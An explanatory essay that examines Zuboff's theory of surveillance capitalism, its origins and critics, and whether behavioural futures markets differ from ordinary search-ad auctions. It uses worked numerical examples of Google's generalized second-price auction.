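# Surveillance capitalism: Zuboff's concept, its critics, and whether it names a distinct economic logic

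## What does Zuboff mean by surveillance capitalism, and where did the term come from?

Surveillance capitalism is the name Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist and professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gives to an economic order in which companies make money by recording what people do and predicting what they will do next. The companies take human experience (a search, a drive to work, a conversation in the kitchen) as free raw material, turn it into data, use the data to predict how people are likely to behave, and sell those predictions to other businesses. According to Zuboff, Google invented this way of making money in the early 2000s, with advertisers as its first customers, and most internet companies have since copied it.

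In *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, an extract from her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff argues that people who use a free service are the source of the raw material, not the product, as the usual saying has it. The customers, in her view, are the businesses that buy the predictions.

Zuboff's opening example is the smart home. In 2000, engineers at Georgia Tech designed an "Aware Home" full of sensors. They assumed the data would belong to the people living there and planned to store it on small computers the occupants wore. By 2018, Google's Nest thermostat could do many of the same things, but it sent its data to Google's servers under terms that allowed sharing with third parties. Two University of London scholars estimated that a buyer who connected the thermostat to other devices and apps would have to read nearly a thousand contracts to know what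 the purchase involved. The two systems use similar technology but differ in who gets the knowledge and what they do with it, which is why Zuboff insists that she is describing a kind of capitalism and that the same machines could serve another kind.

### The eight-part definition

The 2019 book begins with a dictionary-style definition in eight parts, which mix descriptions of a business with historical claims and moral and political accusations.

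| Part | Zuboff's claim, in paraphrase | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A new economic order treats human experience as free raw material for hidden extraction, prediction and sale | Description of a business |
| 2 | A parasitic economic logic makes the production of goods and services serve a worldwide system for changing behaviour | Description of a business, with a charge in "parasitic" |
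| 3 | Capitalism has undergone a "rogue mutation", with concentrations of wealth, knowledge and power that have no precedent | History |
| 4 | This logic provides the framework for a wider surveillance economy | Description of a business |
| 5 | It threatens human nature now as gravely as industrial capitalism threatened the natural world in the last two centuries | Moral charge |
| 6 | It gives rise to "instrumentarian" power, which works by measuring and modifying behaviour, and which challenges market democracy | Political charge |
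| 7 | It is a movement to impose a collective order that rests on total certainty | Political charge |
| 8 | It takes away essential human rights and amounts to a coup from above against the people's sovereignty | Moral and political charge |

Critics seldom reject all eight parts. Evidence that companies kept files on their customers in the nineteenth century counts against part 3 and the word "new" in part 1, but not against part 8. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, disputes the idea of a new capitalism, while Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, accepts that much of the harm is real but blames monopoly for it. Parts 2 and 6 also depend on the factual claim that firms can change behaviour reliably and on a large scale. If they cannot, the charge of domination is much weaker, but part 1 could still be a fair account of how an advertising company gets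 its data.

### Where the term came from

Zuboff had been writing about computers and power for more than thirty years before the book. At Harvard, according to Rob Lucas's sketch of her career in New Left Review, she studied with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who explained conduct by rewards and punishments and who later became one of her main targets. Her first book, *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), came out of long visits to American workplaces that were bringing in computers. She argued that computers automate work, as earlier machines did, but also "informate" it (her coinage), meaning that they produce information about it. The system that runs a paper mill, for example, continuously records what happens in the mill, including what the workers do. Workers who can read this record can learn from it and take on more skilled and responsible jobs, but managers who keep it to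 themselves can use it to watch everyone else. John Naughton's Observer article *The goal is to automate us* (2019) calls the 1988 book the most insightful account of its time of how digital technology was changing work. Much of Zuboff's later theory extends its argument from the workplace to the internet and from workers to the whole population.

Zuboff then turned to newspaper essays. *Recent Articles*, a dated list on her website, places the first in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German daily, on 25 June 2013, the month Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much the agency was collecting. In *Dark Google*, Zuboff (2014) warned of Google as a "new absolute power". The term "surveillance capitalism" first appears in her list on 15 September 2014, in the summary of an essay against big data.

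By then, the sociologist John Bellamy Foster and the communication scholar Robert McChesney had already used the phrase with another meaning, as the title of an article in the July–August 2014 issue of Monthly Review, an American socialist magazine. *Surveillance Capitalism* starts from an old worry in Marxist economics that large corporations can produce more than they can profitably sell, so the economy stagnates unless something absorbs the surplus. After 1945, they argue, military spending and advertising absorbed most of it in the United States, and finance joined them after the crisis of the 1970s. All three collected information about people. The army kept dossiers on more than seven million citizens, marketers studied shoppers, and lenders built databases of household income and debt. They cite rough estimates that by the mid-2000s marketing and the military each cost about $1 trillion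 a year, and finance, insurance and property about $2.5 trillion.

Foster and McChesney link marketing to the military through Neil McElroy, whom they credit with inventing modern brand management at Procter & Gamble. He became US defence secretary in 1957 and proposed the research agency that went on to build ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Their account starts with the state and the whole post-war economy, whereas Zuboff's starts with a discovery inside one company. The two accounts overlap towards the end of the article, where Foster and McChesney call surveillance of the population the main way of making money on the internet.

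Vincent Mosco, a Canadian scholar of the economics and politics of communication, was using the phrase at about the same time. In Litwin Books' *Interview with Vincent Mosco about his new book*, on *To the Cloud* (2014), he pairs "surveillance capitalism" with "the surveillance state" and says that both have a large stake in cloud computing. Sullivan (2014), in *Vincent Mosco, To the Cloud*, reports that Mosco's main privacy concern was the revenue companies earn from their users' own data. This concern is closer to Zuboff's meaning of the term than to Foster and McChesney's.

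Who coined the term is disputed. Monthly Review's editors claim in their note *June 2018 (Volume 70, Number 2)* that the magazine did, and complain that Zuboff took it up in 2015 "without attribution". The Economist's columnist, who found the phrase useful but thought Zuboff "lays it on too thick", credits her with coining it in 2014. By the dates, Monthly Review was first by a couple of months, although its editors put her first use a year too late. Being first doesn't show that she got the term from the magazine, and the phrase was not hard to come up with after Snowden. The editors' more important complaint is that Zuboff's narrower meaning cuts surveillance off from class and from the partnership between corporations and the military. This is partly fair, because although she writes that the security agencies sheltered Google after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in her account they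 helped a business that had its own commercial origin.

In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) turned the phrase into a theory. The paper is a close reading of two articles by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who had listed what firms can do once a computer records every transaction: analyse the data, write contracts that monitoring will enforce, personalise services, and experiment continuously. "Big Other" is her name for the network of devices that does the recording. Unlike Orwell's Big Brother, it has no single centre and nobody can step outside it. In her conclusion, Zuboff still left open whether surveillance capitalism would dominate or prove an evolutionary dead end.

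Zuboff did not stay this cautious. By 2016, in *The Secrets of Surveillance Capitalism*, she was writing that surveillance had hijacked capitalism, and her 2019 book treats the new form as on its way to dominance. She has also applied the term to more companies. In 2019 she described Apple as a company that surveillance capitalism threatened from outside and divided within. In *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Zuboff (2022) counted it among the surveillance capitalist giants, with Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Apple earns most of its revenue by selling devices, so including it makes the term harder to use as a description of one particular kind of business.

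### The ideas behind the definition

Zuboff's central technical term is *logic of accumulation*, which means the way a type of business gets its inputs, makes its profit and is driven to grow. In her account, managers take this logic for granted, and it determines what a firm measures, whom it values and what counts as success. Her example is airlines, which hold immense amounts of information and all use it to much the same ends, because investors judge them by the same standards. In a 2020 piece for Project Syndicate, she describes surveillance capitalism as the newest stage of capitalism, after the industrial, managerial and financial stages.

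Zuboff's evidence for a break with the past is that the new firms do not need the public as the old ones did. Henry Ford paid his workers five dollars a day partly because he needed people who could afford cars. In 1990 the three largest Detroit carmakers had revenues of $250 billion and 1.2 million employees; in 2014 the three largest Silicon Valley companies had revenues of $247 billion and 137,000 employees. This difference mostly reflects software and automation, and it would also hold for a company that sold programs for cash and recorded nothing about anyone. Her stronger argument is that a firm has less reason to treat its users well if advertisers pay and users do not.

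The argument depends on a distinction between two forms of advertising. *Contextual advertising* matches the page or search query, so an advertisement for running shoes appears beside an article on marathons. *Targeted advertising* uses what a company knows or infers about the person, so the same advertisement follows the reader to a recipe site. Foster and McChesney write that companies once bought newspaper space and hoped readers would notice, but can now find readers anywhere without paying for journalism. Only targeted advertising needs a file on the individual. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine has already revealed what they want, so the search engine can sell some advertising without any surveillance in Zuboff's sense, and a personal file has to add something advertisers think is worth paying for.

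Zuboff takes the idea of *primitive accumulation* from Marx. Marx asked how capitalism could have started, given that it needs some people with money to invest and many others with nothing to sell except their labour. He answered that it started by force. Landowners enclosed the English commons, colonial powers plundered abroad, and people who had lived off the land had to look for wages. Zuboff sees a similar taking at the start of the data economy, when Google declared the records of people's searches its own without buying them from the people who had made them, before any buying and selling began.

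The obvious objection is that people who search online, unlike villagers who lost their common, get an answer and pay nothing for it. Varian argues that people share private information because they get something in return, as they do with a doctor or a lawyer. Zuboff replies that doctors and lawyers answer to professional bodies and the law, and that few users know what Google collects or could easily do without Google. She says users lose the right to decide what others may know about them, and that companies accumulate this right and use it to keep their own operations secret. A Pew Research Center survey she cites only partly supports her. In it, 91 per cent of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control of their personal data, but 55 per cent were also willing to share some information to use online services for free.

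Zuboff also draws heavily on the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that market society depends on three *fictitious commodities*: labour, land and money. They are traded as if they had been made for sale, although labour is human life, land is nature, and money is a means of exchange. Polanyi thought that an unrestrained market in them would destroy people and soil. In 2015 Zuboff added a fourth fiction, in which "reality" becomes "behaviour" that firms can buy and sell. By 2019 she had replaced reality with human experience, which made the claim narrower and easier to understand. The comparison supports a case for regulation, since societies did limit the trade in labour with laws on hours and safety. But it is a loose comparison, because employers do buy hours of work and developers do buy land, while advertisers buy only a prediction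 or a place on a screen that someone has made with the help of people's experience.

### Three questions in one

Arguments about surveillance capitalism often mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the practices are new, which historians can investigate by looking for earlier firms that gathered personal data and sold what they learned. The second is whether the practices form a distinct economic logic, which depends on how the companies earn their money and whether older ideas such as advertising, rent or monopoly already explain it. The third is whether the practices are harmful, which depends on what they do to people and what rights people ought to have.

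Zuboff ties the three together with the word "unprecedented". She argues that people fail to see what has no precedent because they fit it to what they already know, as the first people to see a car did when they called it a horseless carriage. This may explain why someone would overlook a new form of capitalism, but it isn't evidence that one exists. It can also make the theory too hard to challenge, because a historian who finds a resemblance in the past can be said to have failed to see what is new.

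Whether a practice is harmful, whether it is new, and whether it follows a new economic logic are separate questions. If lenders and marketers were already building intrusive databases before Google had any revenue, the practice is old but no more excusable. Automatic auctions for space on a web page were once new, but a technique like that can still belong to the old business of selling an audience to advertisers. A new economic logic also need not be bad. In *The Support Economy* (2002), Zuboff and her husband, the businessman Jim Maxmin, welcomed a new form of capitalism that they said digital technology was about to produce, one that would serve individuals' needs.

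## How is behavioural surplus supposed to turn experience into profit?

In Zuboff's account, the profit comes from a second use of data that Google first collected to improve its search engine. *Behavioural surplus* is her name for behavioural data beyond what a company needs to improve its product or service. The theory is easiest to follow through what Google does with the record of a single search. Suppose a woman types "knee pain after running" into Google, skips the first three results, opens the fourth and does not come back to the list.

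### From a search log to a sale

Google's computers log the query, the time and the click. In the company's early years, according to Zuboff, its staff treated these logs as waste and stored them carelessly, until they saw that they could use them to improve the search engine. If many people with sore knees skip three results and settle on the fourth, the fourth is probably the most useful, so Google can move it up the page, where the next person finds it sooner. Zuboff calls this loop the *behavioural value reinvestment cycle*. The value people produce by searching all returns to them as better results. She says this left Google with nothing to turn into capital.

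It also left Google without much income. The company planned to license its search engine to other businesses and sold some advertisements tied to search terms that the advertisers picked. When the dotcom boom collapsed in 2000 and 2001, investors threatened to pull out, and Google's leaders decided to use the logs to sell more advertising. They wanted to predict the *click-through rate*, the share of people who click on an advertisement after seeing it. Zuboff calls this rate the first prediction product to succeed worldwide. Google now uses the record of the woman's search a second time, to predict which advertisement she, or someone like her, will click on.

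At this point the record becomes *raw material* in Zuboff's sense, and Google can infer more from it than the woman typed. From this query and a few earlier ones, it might guess that she runs several times a week, is over forty and would spend money to get rid of the pain. Zuboff reports that a patent application Google filed in 2003 covers ways of inferring facts about users even when they have deliberately withheld them for privacy. A patent application shows what a company considered doing, not necessarily what it did, but this one strongly suggests that Google wanted more than what people chose to tell it.

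In Zuboff's account, machine intelligence then turns the surplus into *prediction products*, which are calculations of what a person or group will do. For the woman with the sore knee, the product might be a 4 per cent chance that she will click on an advertisement for running shoes. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of the 2019 book, Zuboff calls machine intelligence the new "means of production", Marx's phrase for factories and machines. Zuboff's *Caveat Usor* (2020) cites Facebook's own description of one such system, which took in trillions of data points a day and made more than six million predictions a second. Zuboff thinks Google can deny that it sells personal data because it keeps the data and sells the predictions it makes from them.

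Advertisers are the buyers. Suppose a shoe company will pay $1 for a click and a physiotherapy clinic will pay $2, and the woman has a 4 per cent chance of clicking on the shoes and a 1 per cent chance of clicking on the clinic. If Google assumes the chances are equal, it shows the clinic, which pays more per click, and earns 2 cents on average (1 per cent of $2). With the right predictions, it shows the shoes and earns 4 cents on average, so the predictions are worth 2 cents. Real auctions set prices by more complicated rules, but the reason for predicting is the same, and Google faces this kind of choice billions of times a day.

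Zuboff's main evidence that the discovery paid is Google's revenue, which rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Zuboff calls this 3,590 per cent increase the "surveillance dividend". But the figures cover everything Google earned. Many more people were searching by 2004, and advertisers could still buy a search term and reach everyone who typed it. The increase shows that search advertising was enormously profitable, but not how much of the money came from behavioural surplus.

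The two are hard to separate because Google can use its logs in different ways. It can learn from millions of past searches that people who type "knee pain after running" tend to click on shoes. This requires other people's search history and the woman's words this evening, but no profile of her. Google can also combine her own searches into a profile and show her the shoes again next week, beside a recipe. Zuboff counts both as behavioural surplus, although most of her charges (spying, lost privacy, manipulation of the individual) apply much better to profiling than to the use of pooled logs.

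### Why companies have to keep collecting

Zuboff argues that a company in this business has to collect more than search logs. Its customers pay for good predictions, its rivals are trying to make better ones, and better predictions need more data. She calls the resulting pressure the *extraction imperative*. It pushes companies to seek *economies of scale*, because a company learns little from one search about a knee but can analyse a billion searches to find which words tend to come before a purchase.

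After a while, more of the same data doesn't help much, and companies look for data that forecast behaviour more reliably. Zuboff calls this pressure the *prediction imperative*. It leads to *economies of scope*, which come from variety in the data. Collection spreads from the browser to the phone, the car and the home, so that the location of the woman's phone might show whether she has given up running. It also goes deeper into the person. Zuboff writes that, besides what people post and where they walk, companies look at whether they use exclamation marks, how strong the colours in their photographs are and how their shoulders stoop. Zuboff rejects the popular idea of an "attention economy" because refusing a website attention doesn't protect people from the collection of signals they don't know they are giving.

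The surest way to predict what people will do is to make them do it. Zuboff uses *economies of action* for the gains a company makes by intervening in the behaviour it has predicted. A company might put a "buy" button for shoes on a runner's phone at the end of a run, when her endorphins are high, instead of waiting for her to look for them. Zuboff also gives the examples of a car whose engine shuts down when the driver is late with an insurance payment, and Pokémon Go, a phone game that sent players to look for imaginary creatures in real streets while restaurants and shops paid its makers to bring players to their doors. She says data scientists call this a shift from monitoring to *actuation*, in which they know enough about a machine to operate it from a distance, and she thinks companies now treat people the same way.

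These steps follow less strictly than the word "imperative" suggests. A company gains from collecting more data only as long as the better predictions are worth more than the cost of collection. Zuboff says that extraction must move towards totality, which would be true if predictions kept improving or if the data were free. Search logs are nearly free to collect, but data from cars and kitchens requires sensors that cost money. The pressure to extract more is also supposed to come from competition, yet in her later work a handful of companies control most of the market. These companies may still compete for advertising budgets, but a company with few rivals could also decide that it has enough data.

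The step from prediction to intervention has another weakness, because advertisers don't really want certainty. Google can already be 96 per cent sure that the woman will not click on the shoes. If a cleverer advertisement doubles her chance of clicking, from 4 to 8 per cent, the shoe company benefits even though the outcome is harder to predict. The same is true of one of Zuboff's own examples. According to a Facebook document leaked in 2018, the company offered advertisers "loyalty prediction", which identified customers likely to switch to another brand, so that the advertiser could try to make the prediction false by winning them back.

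Companies sell two things, information about what people will do and a chance to change it. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, Zuboff describes customers who want to buy knowledge of future behaviour "and/or" to influence it. The two become one product only if a company can guarantee the result, which takes far more control over people than a good forecast does.

### Big Other and instrumentarian power

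If companies can shape behaviour, they have power over people, and Zuboff thinks the usual words for this power are wrong. She calls it *instrumentarian power*, which works by measuring and modifying behaviour, without violence or ideology. The name refers both to the instruments that record and steer behaviour, such as phones, sensors and software, and to the people who become instruments of somebody else's profit. Companies exercise this power through the devices of "Big Other".

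Other critics had called Google and Facebook totalitarian. Zuboff objects that totalitarian states used terror to try to remake their subjects from within, whereas instrumentarian power has no doctrine to teach and "arrives with a cappuccino, not a gun." A company selling running shoes doesn't care whether a customer runs for her health, out of vanity or to get away from her family, as long as it can observe what she does and what makes her buy. Zuboff calls this attitude *radical indifference* and traces it to behaviourism, the school of psychology of her former teacher Skinner, which studied conduct and left inner experience alone. Instrumentarian power also started as a way of making money, unlike totalitarianism, which started as a political project.

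The distinction answers the easy objection that nobody was ever sent to a camp for ignoring an advertisement. It is harder to maintain when the customers are politicians. In 2022 Zuboff describes instrumentarian power as something that people can "own or rent", and a political party that rents it usually has a doctrine. The company's indifference to what people think does not protect them from a customer who cares very much. Her example of a car that stops when the driver falls behind on insurance payments has a different problem, because it describes ordinary coercion by a creditor with better equipment. Zuboff says that instrumentarian power works outside people's awareness, but the driver knows exactly what has happened and why.

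Zuboff also thinks it is bad for democracy that the new firms do not need the public as Ford did. She calls the old mutual need *organic reciprocities*. She draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that Britain became a democracy in the nineteenth century partly because its elites needed the masses to work and so had a lot to lose by repressing them. People now need Google for work, news, schooling and friends, but she thinks Google does not need them in the same way.

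This goes too far. A shoe company won't pay for clicks from people who can't afford shoes, so Google needs a public with money to spend as much as Ford did, though indirectly. It also needs people to keep searching, or it has no data and nowhere to put advertisements. Zuboff answers that people have no real way out, because everyday life runs through the same channels as data collection, and that they can't object to what they don't know about. This explains well why users have little bargaining power. But a telephone monopoly had much the same hold over its subscribers, who were paying customers, so the cause may be a lack of alternatives more than the trade in predictions.

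### Is anything really left over?

Data are *non-rival*, the economists' term for things that one person can use without leaving less for another. This makes them unlike a farmer's surplus grain, which the household can't eat once it has been sold. Google can use the record of the knee search to improve its results and to choose an advertisement at the same time, and still have the whole record. Zuboff's description of the early years is therefore rather odd. She says that better search "used up" all the value that users created, but it can't have used up the logs, because Google still had them to turn to when it needed money.

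The most natural reading of surplus is as a quantity, the data companies collect beyond what they need, but this would exclude many of the logs with which, according to Zuboff, the business began. Kenneth Lipartito, a business historian, reads it this way in *Surveillance Capitalism: The Broken Icon of Shoshana Zuboff* (2021). Zuboff's own diagram in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* supports him, since she explains there that companies record more behaviour than they need to improve the service. On this reading, though, only data with no use except in advertising would count as surplus. The knee search wouldn't count, because Google does use it to improve the service.

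By 2020 Zuboff had revised her account slightly, locating the surplus in signals within the data, including data that people have freely given. A photograph that a woman wanted to show her friends may also, through its colours, give a clue to her mood. On this account, the surplus need not be a separate set of leftover data. Yet Zuboff still defines it as "more than what is required for service improvement", so somebody has to decide what a service requires.

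In practice the company decides which data its service needs, and a company that offers personalisation can say that it needs everything. A map app needs the user's location to give directions, the speed of thousands of other phones to warn her of a traffic jam, and her diary to suggest that she leave early. Facebook describes its prediction system as the key to "personalized experiences", and by similar reasoning a well-chosen advertisement is a service too. If anything that improves the service is necessary, there may be no surplus. Counting only the bare minimum as necessary makes nearly everything surplus, including the logs that Google used to improve its results before 2001, which Zuboff regards as harmless, because a search engine can work without learning from anybody's clicks, though less well.

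Zuboff could give a better answer by drawing the line by purpose. Zuboff writes that companies' predictions are about individuals but "are not for individuals". The 2019 book also places a company outside surveillance capitalism if it collects behavioural data with permission and only to improve its product. The line then depends on who benefits from a use of the data and whether the person agreed to it. Suppose the woman sees a doctor about her knee, and the doctor takes notes and later sells an insurer an estimate of her future health. Even if the doctor recorded only what the treatment required, using the notes for the insurer is wrong because she gave the information to get treatment. European data-protection law has a similar principle, purpose limitation, which limits companies' use of personal data for purposes other than the one they collected it for.

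Non-rivalry doesn't undermine this version, because the same record can be used properly or improperly. This version also helps us judge the claim that relevant advertising is a service. When Google moves up the result that helped earlier runners, it does what its users would want. When it chooses an advertisement, it also considers what the advertiser pays. In the earlier example, it showed the woman the shoes because they brought in 4 cents on average. If the clinic raised its offer from $2 to $5 a click, its advertisement would bring in 5 cents on average and Google would show that instead, although nothing about the woman or her knee had changed.

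Defining surplus by purpose creates problems, though. Many uses of data serve both the company and the user. Google hoped to make money one day from the users whom better search attracted, and a runner may be glad to see an advert for shoes. People will judge such cases differently. More seriously, the definition makes "surplus" a name for a conflict of interest rather than for a material that companies extract, and a newspaper with advertisers or a financial adviser on commission has such a conflict too. (Marxists object to the word for a separate reason, since for Marx surplus value comes from labour.) Zuboff can still say that companies are under pressure to collect more and more data, but the pressure then comes from the price of better predictions, and the image of extraction adds little to the explanation.

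### How the theory changed in 2020 and 2022

In her 2020 chapter, Zuboff shifts the emphasis from taking data to unequal knowledge. She begins with Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who had lost his home to foreclosure. The matter was long settled, but a search for his name still brought up the foreclosure notice. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a "right to be forgotten", and Eric Schmidt of Google complained that the court had struck the wrong balance between this right and the right to know. Zuboff replies that the case concerned a single right, the right to know about a person's past, and whether it belonged first to that person or to Google.

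Zuboff calls these *epistemic rights*, meaning rights to learn and to know, above all to know about one's own life and to decide who else may. Privacy is their effect, because people who have these rights can keep things to themselves. *Epistemic inequality* is the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. She pictures it as two texts. People write and read the first themselves, in their searches, posts and photographs. Companies compile a "shadow text" from it, which only the companies can read. The woman can see her search results, but not the guess about her age or the 4 per cent.

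This suits non-rival data better than the language of theft, which Zuboff also keeps. When Google copies the record of a search, the woman still knows everything she knew before, but she can't see what Google has worked out from it. The Spanish case is a strange illustration, because Costeja González knew all about his foreclosure and wanted other people not to find it. If unequal knowledge were the whole harm, a company could remedy much of it by showing people their profiles, and then go on selling advertisements as before. Zuboff wouldn't accept that remedy, since her epistemic rights include the right to withhold information, but that right is very close to the ordinary idea of privacy.

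In a more ambitious 2022 paper, Zuboff describes surveillance capitalism as an *institutional order*, a set of arrangements that reproduces itself and competes with democracy for the power to govern. She argues that it develops in four stages. At each stage, companies take over decisions that should belong to a democratic society and cause a new kind of harm.

| Stage | What companies do | What they come to govern | Harm to society |
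|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Economies of scale | Turn human behaviour into a commodity by extracting data in secret | Rights over knowledge of people's own lives | Loss of privacy; "epistemic chaos", in which false information spreads freely |
| 2. Economies of learning | Concentrate data, computers and scientists in a few firms | What becomes knowledge, and who gets it | Epistemic inequality |
| 3. Economies of action | Shape behaviour from a distance | Individual and collective behaviour | An artificial version of reality replaces the one people build together |
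| 4. Economies of domination | Use control of digital infrastructure against governments | "The governance of governance" | The weakening of social life itself |

Economies of scope are no longer a separate stage, and economies of learning are new. Zuboff also gives the state a much larger role. In the 1990s, American governments left internet companies almost unregulated, which secured their supply of data. After the September 2001 attacks, the security agencies wanted that data, which secured demand for it. This partly answers the complaint by Monthly Review's editors that she had separated surveillance from the state.

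The mechanism has become a loop that runs from engagement to extraction, prediction, revenue and then more engagement. Zuboff's chief example is Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed. After activity fell in 2017, the company began to score posts by the comments and reactions they attracted, and showed high-scoring posts to more people. Its own researchers warned that this rewarded anger and division. Zuboff explains the choice by radical indifference, since an angry comment yields as much data as a kind one. A simpler explanation is that people who stay longer see more advertisements. A commercial television channel has the same reason to broadcast whatever keeps its viewers watching, even if it knows nothing about them. The loop would therefore continue without extraction, though perhaps more slowly.

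Stage four is even further from the sale of predictions. Zuboff's example is the contact-tracing dispute of April 2020. A coalition of 130 scientists from eight European countries was designing a system to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Apple and Google then announced their own system for iPhones and Android phones, which was incompatible with the European one. The two companies showed remarkable power over elected governments, but they had that power because they made the software on nearly every phone, and would have had it even if they had never sold an advertisement. Their system also stored contact records on each user's phone, so it gathered less data centrally than some governments wanted.

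Zuboff bases her remedy on the order of the stages. If disinformation and manipulation grow out of the secret extraction of data in stage one, governments can't cure them by regulating what comes later, and must abolish the extraction. She compares regulation to setting the number of hours a five-year-old may work in a factory. Britain did start restricting child labour in roughly that way. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older ones, and stricter laws followed over many decades.

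## Is a behavioural futures market more than an advertising auction?

Zuboff wants governments to abolish the secret extraction of data. This would also cut off the supply to what she calls *behavioural futures markets*, where businesses buy predictions of what people will do. In *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus* she describes these markets as a new kind that "trades exclusively in future behavior" and brings in most of surveillance capitalism's profits. Her first example is the auction for advertisements beside search results. Economists have worked out the rules of this auction, and Google has published its revenue, so outsiders can check this part of her theory better than most other parts.

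### How Google sells a search

Before the woman with the sore knee searched for "knee pain", a physiotherapy clinic and a shoe company had each told Google the most they would pay for a click from someone making that search. When she searched, Google's software compared the two bids and put the winner's advertisement on her page. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explain the rules in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (2006). Google multiplies each bid by a "quality score", which at first was the share of people it expected to click on the advertisement. The advertiser with the highest result wins and pays just enough per click to beat the runner-up. If the winner has an expected click rate of c₁, and the runner-up bids b₂ and has an expected click rate of c₂, the winner pays b₂c₂ ÷ c₁ per click.

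Suppose the clinic and the shoe company are competing for one advertising slot, and each bids what a click is worth to it. The clinic bids $2.00 per click and 1 per cent of searchers click on its advertisement, while the shoe company bids $0.80 and 4 per cent click. Over 1,000 views, the clinic would get 10 clicks worth $20 in total, and the shoe company 40 clicks worth $32.

If Google ranked them by bid alone, the clinic would win and pay the shoe company's 80 cents for each of its 10 clicks, so Google would earn $8. If Google ranks them by score, the shoe company wins. To match the clinic's $20, it pays 50 cents for each of its 40 clicks, so Google earns $20. The bids are the same in both cases, and Google knows nothing about any particular searcher. It earns two and a half times as much by using scores because it knows which advertisement people tend to click on.

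Most search pages have room for several advertisements, and the price each advertiser pays depends on the next bid down. Edelman and colleagues give an example with two places, which get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers to whom a click is worth $10, $4 and $2. If all three bid these amounts, the first pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour, and the second pays $2, or $200 an hour. None of them could gain by bidding differently. But if the second place got 190 clicks, the top advertiser would do better to bid less than $4 and take second place, making $8 on each of 190 clicks instead of $6 on each of 200. Advertisers therefore have to consider their rivals' bids as well as the value of a click. Varian, who analysed the same auction independently in *Position Auctions* (2005), found that a model of this kind of bidding described Google's prices reasonably well.

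### When better predictions bring in less money

Zuboff assumes that a company sells more as its predictions get closer to certainty, but the auction doesn't always work like that. Suppose Google learns enough about the searchers to divide them into two equal groups. People in the first group buy a lot of running gear, and 7 per cent of them click on the shoes but 0.5 per cent on the clinic. People in the second group are in more pain, and 1 per cent of them click on the shoes but 1.5 per cent on the clinic. The averages are still 4 per cent for the shoes and 1 per cent for the clinic.

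In 500 views by the first group, the shoe company's clicks are worth $28 and the clinic's would be worth $5, so the shoe company wins and pays $5. In 500 views by the second group, the clinic's clicks are worth $15 and the shoe company's would be worth $4, so the clinic wins and pays $4. The advertisements now reach people who are more interested in them, and the total value of the clicks rises from $32 to $43. But Google's revenue falls from $20 to $9, because neither winner faces a close competing bid. The advertisers keep the remaining $34, up from the $12 that the shoe company kept before.

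More competition reverses the result. If there are two identical clinics and two identical shoe companies, each winner has to pay the full value of its clicks, because its rival would pay as much.

| Results per 1,000 views | Value of the clicks | Google's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic and one shoe company, average click rates only | $32 | $20 |
| One clinic and one shoe company, searchers divided into groups | $43 | $9 |
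| Two of each, average click rates only | $32 | $32 |
| Two of each, searchers divided into groups | $43 | $43 |

Google doesn't have to use everything it knows. With only two advertisers, it could keep using the average click rates and earn its $20. *Bayesian Calibrated Click-Through Auction* (2023) similarly argues that if the seller reveals everything, an advertiser with a high click rate may always beat one that values clicks more, and the seller can earn more by revealing only part of what it knows. In the model of *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (2021), the seller does best by privately giving each bidder imprecise information about click rates.

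Tunuguntla, Mela and Pratt (2026) redesign the auction in *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information*. Advertisers submit a separate bid for each kind of viewer, and the website never tells them which kind is viewing the page. The website earns more when it knows more about its viewers and discloses less. In a simulation with bidding data from a large online retailer, this design raised the website's revenue by 91 per cent compared with the usual auction, and the advertisers gained too. Zuboff could use this result, because it gives companies a reason to hide what they know about people even from their own customers.

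In practice, there is usually enough competition among bidders for better information to raise the seller's revenue. According to Tunuguntla and colleagues, most empirical studies find this effect, and the exceptions come from markets where the information leaves too few bidders. *Context information increases revenue in ad auctions* (2020) examines a policy change that let all buyers see which website they were bidding for. Buyers concentrated on the sites they preferred, and the number of daily buyers per site fell by about 18 per cent from about 45, but most sites earned more. This information was about the website, not the reader, but it affects bidding in the same way.

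This makes the pressure to extract data more uneven than Zuboff suggests. If dozens of shops want to sell shoes to runners, Google gains from knowing more about each runner. If only one clinic treats a rare disease, knowing who has it may mainly save the clinic money. Experiments that test how much tracking adds to revenue measure the combined effect of better matching and weaker competition.

### Is "futures" more than a metaphor?

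In a real futures contract, two parties fix a price now for goods that one will deliver to the other later. A miller might agree in March to buy 5,000 bushels of wheat in September at $6 a bushel. Both the miller and the seller then know in advance how much the wheat will sell for. If September wheat has risen to $7 a bushel by June, the contract is worth about $5,000, and the miller can sell it to a speculator who has no use for wheat.

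Google's auction offers advertisers nothing like this. A bid is a maximum price that the advertiser can change at any time, and Google doesn't promise any clicks in return. The advertisement appears at once, and any click follows within seconds. The shoe company can't buy September's knee searches in March, or sell its clicks to a competitor when the price goes up. Edelman and colleagues call search advertising a perishable service, because nobody can store a search that had no advertisement and sell it later.

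Some older forms of advertising were closer to a futures market. On the early web, from 1994, advertisers typically signed contracts for a fixed number of views at a flat fee. American television networks sell much of their airtime months before the programmes go out. Neither arrangement requires a profile of the individual viewer.

Advertisers in Google's auction don't buy predictions either, at least not directly. Suppose Google expects 4 per cent of searchers to click on the shoe ad and only 2 per cent do. The shoe company pays 50 cents for each of 20 clicks, and Google earns $10 where it expected $20. If Google had known the true rate, it would have shown the clinic's ad instead and earned $16, from 10 clicks at $1.60 each. The shoe company pays only for the clicks it gets, so Google bears the cost of its own mistake. That gives Google a strong reason to predict well, even though no customer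 sees the prediction.

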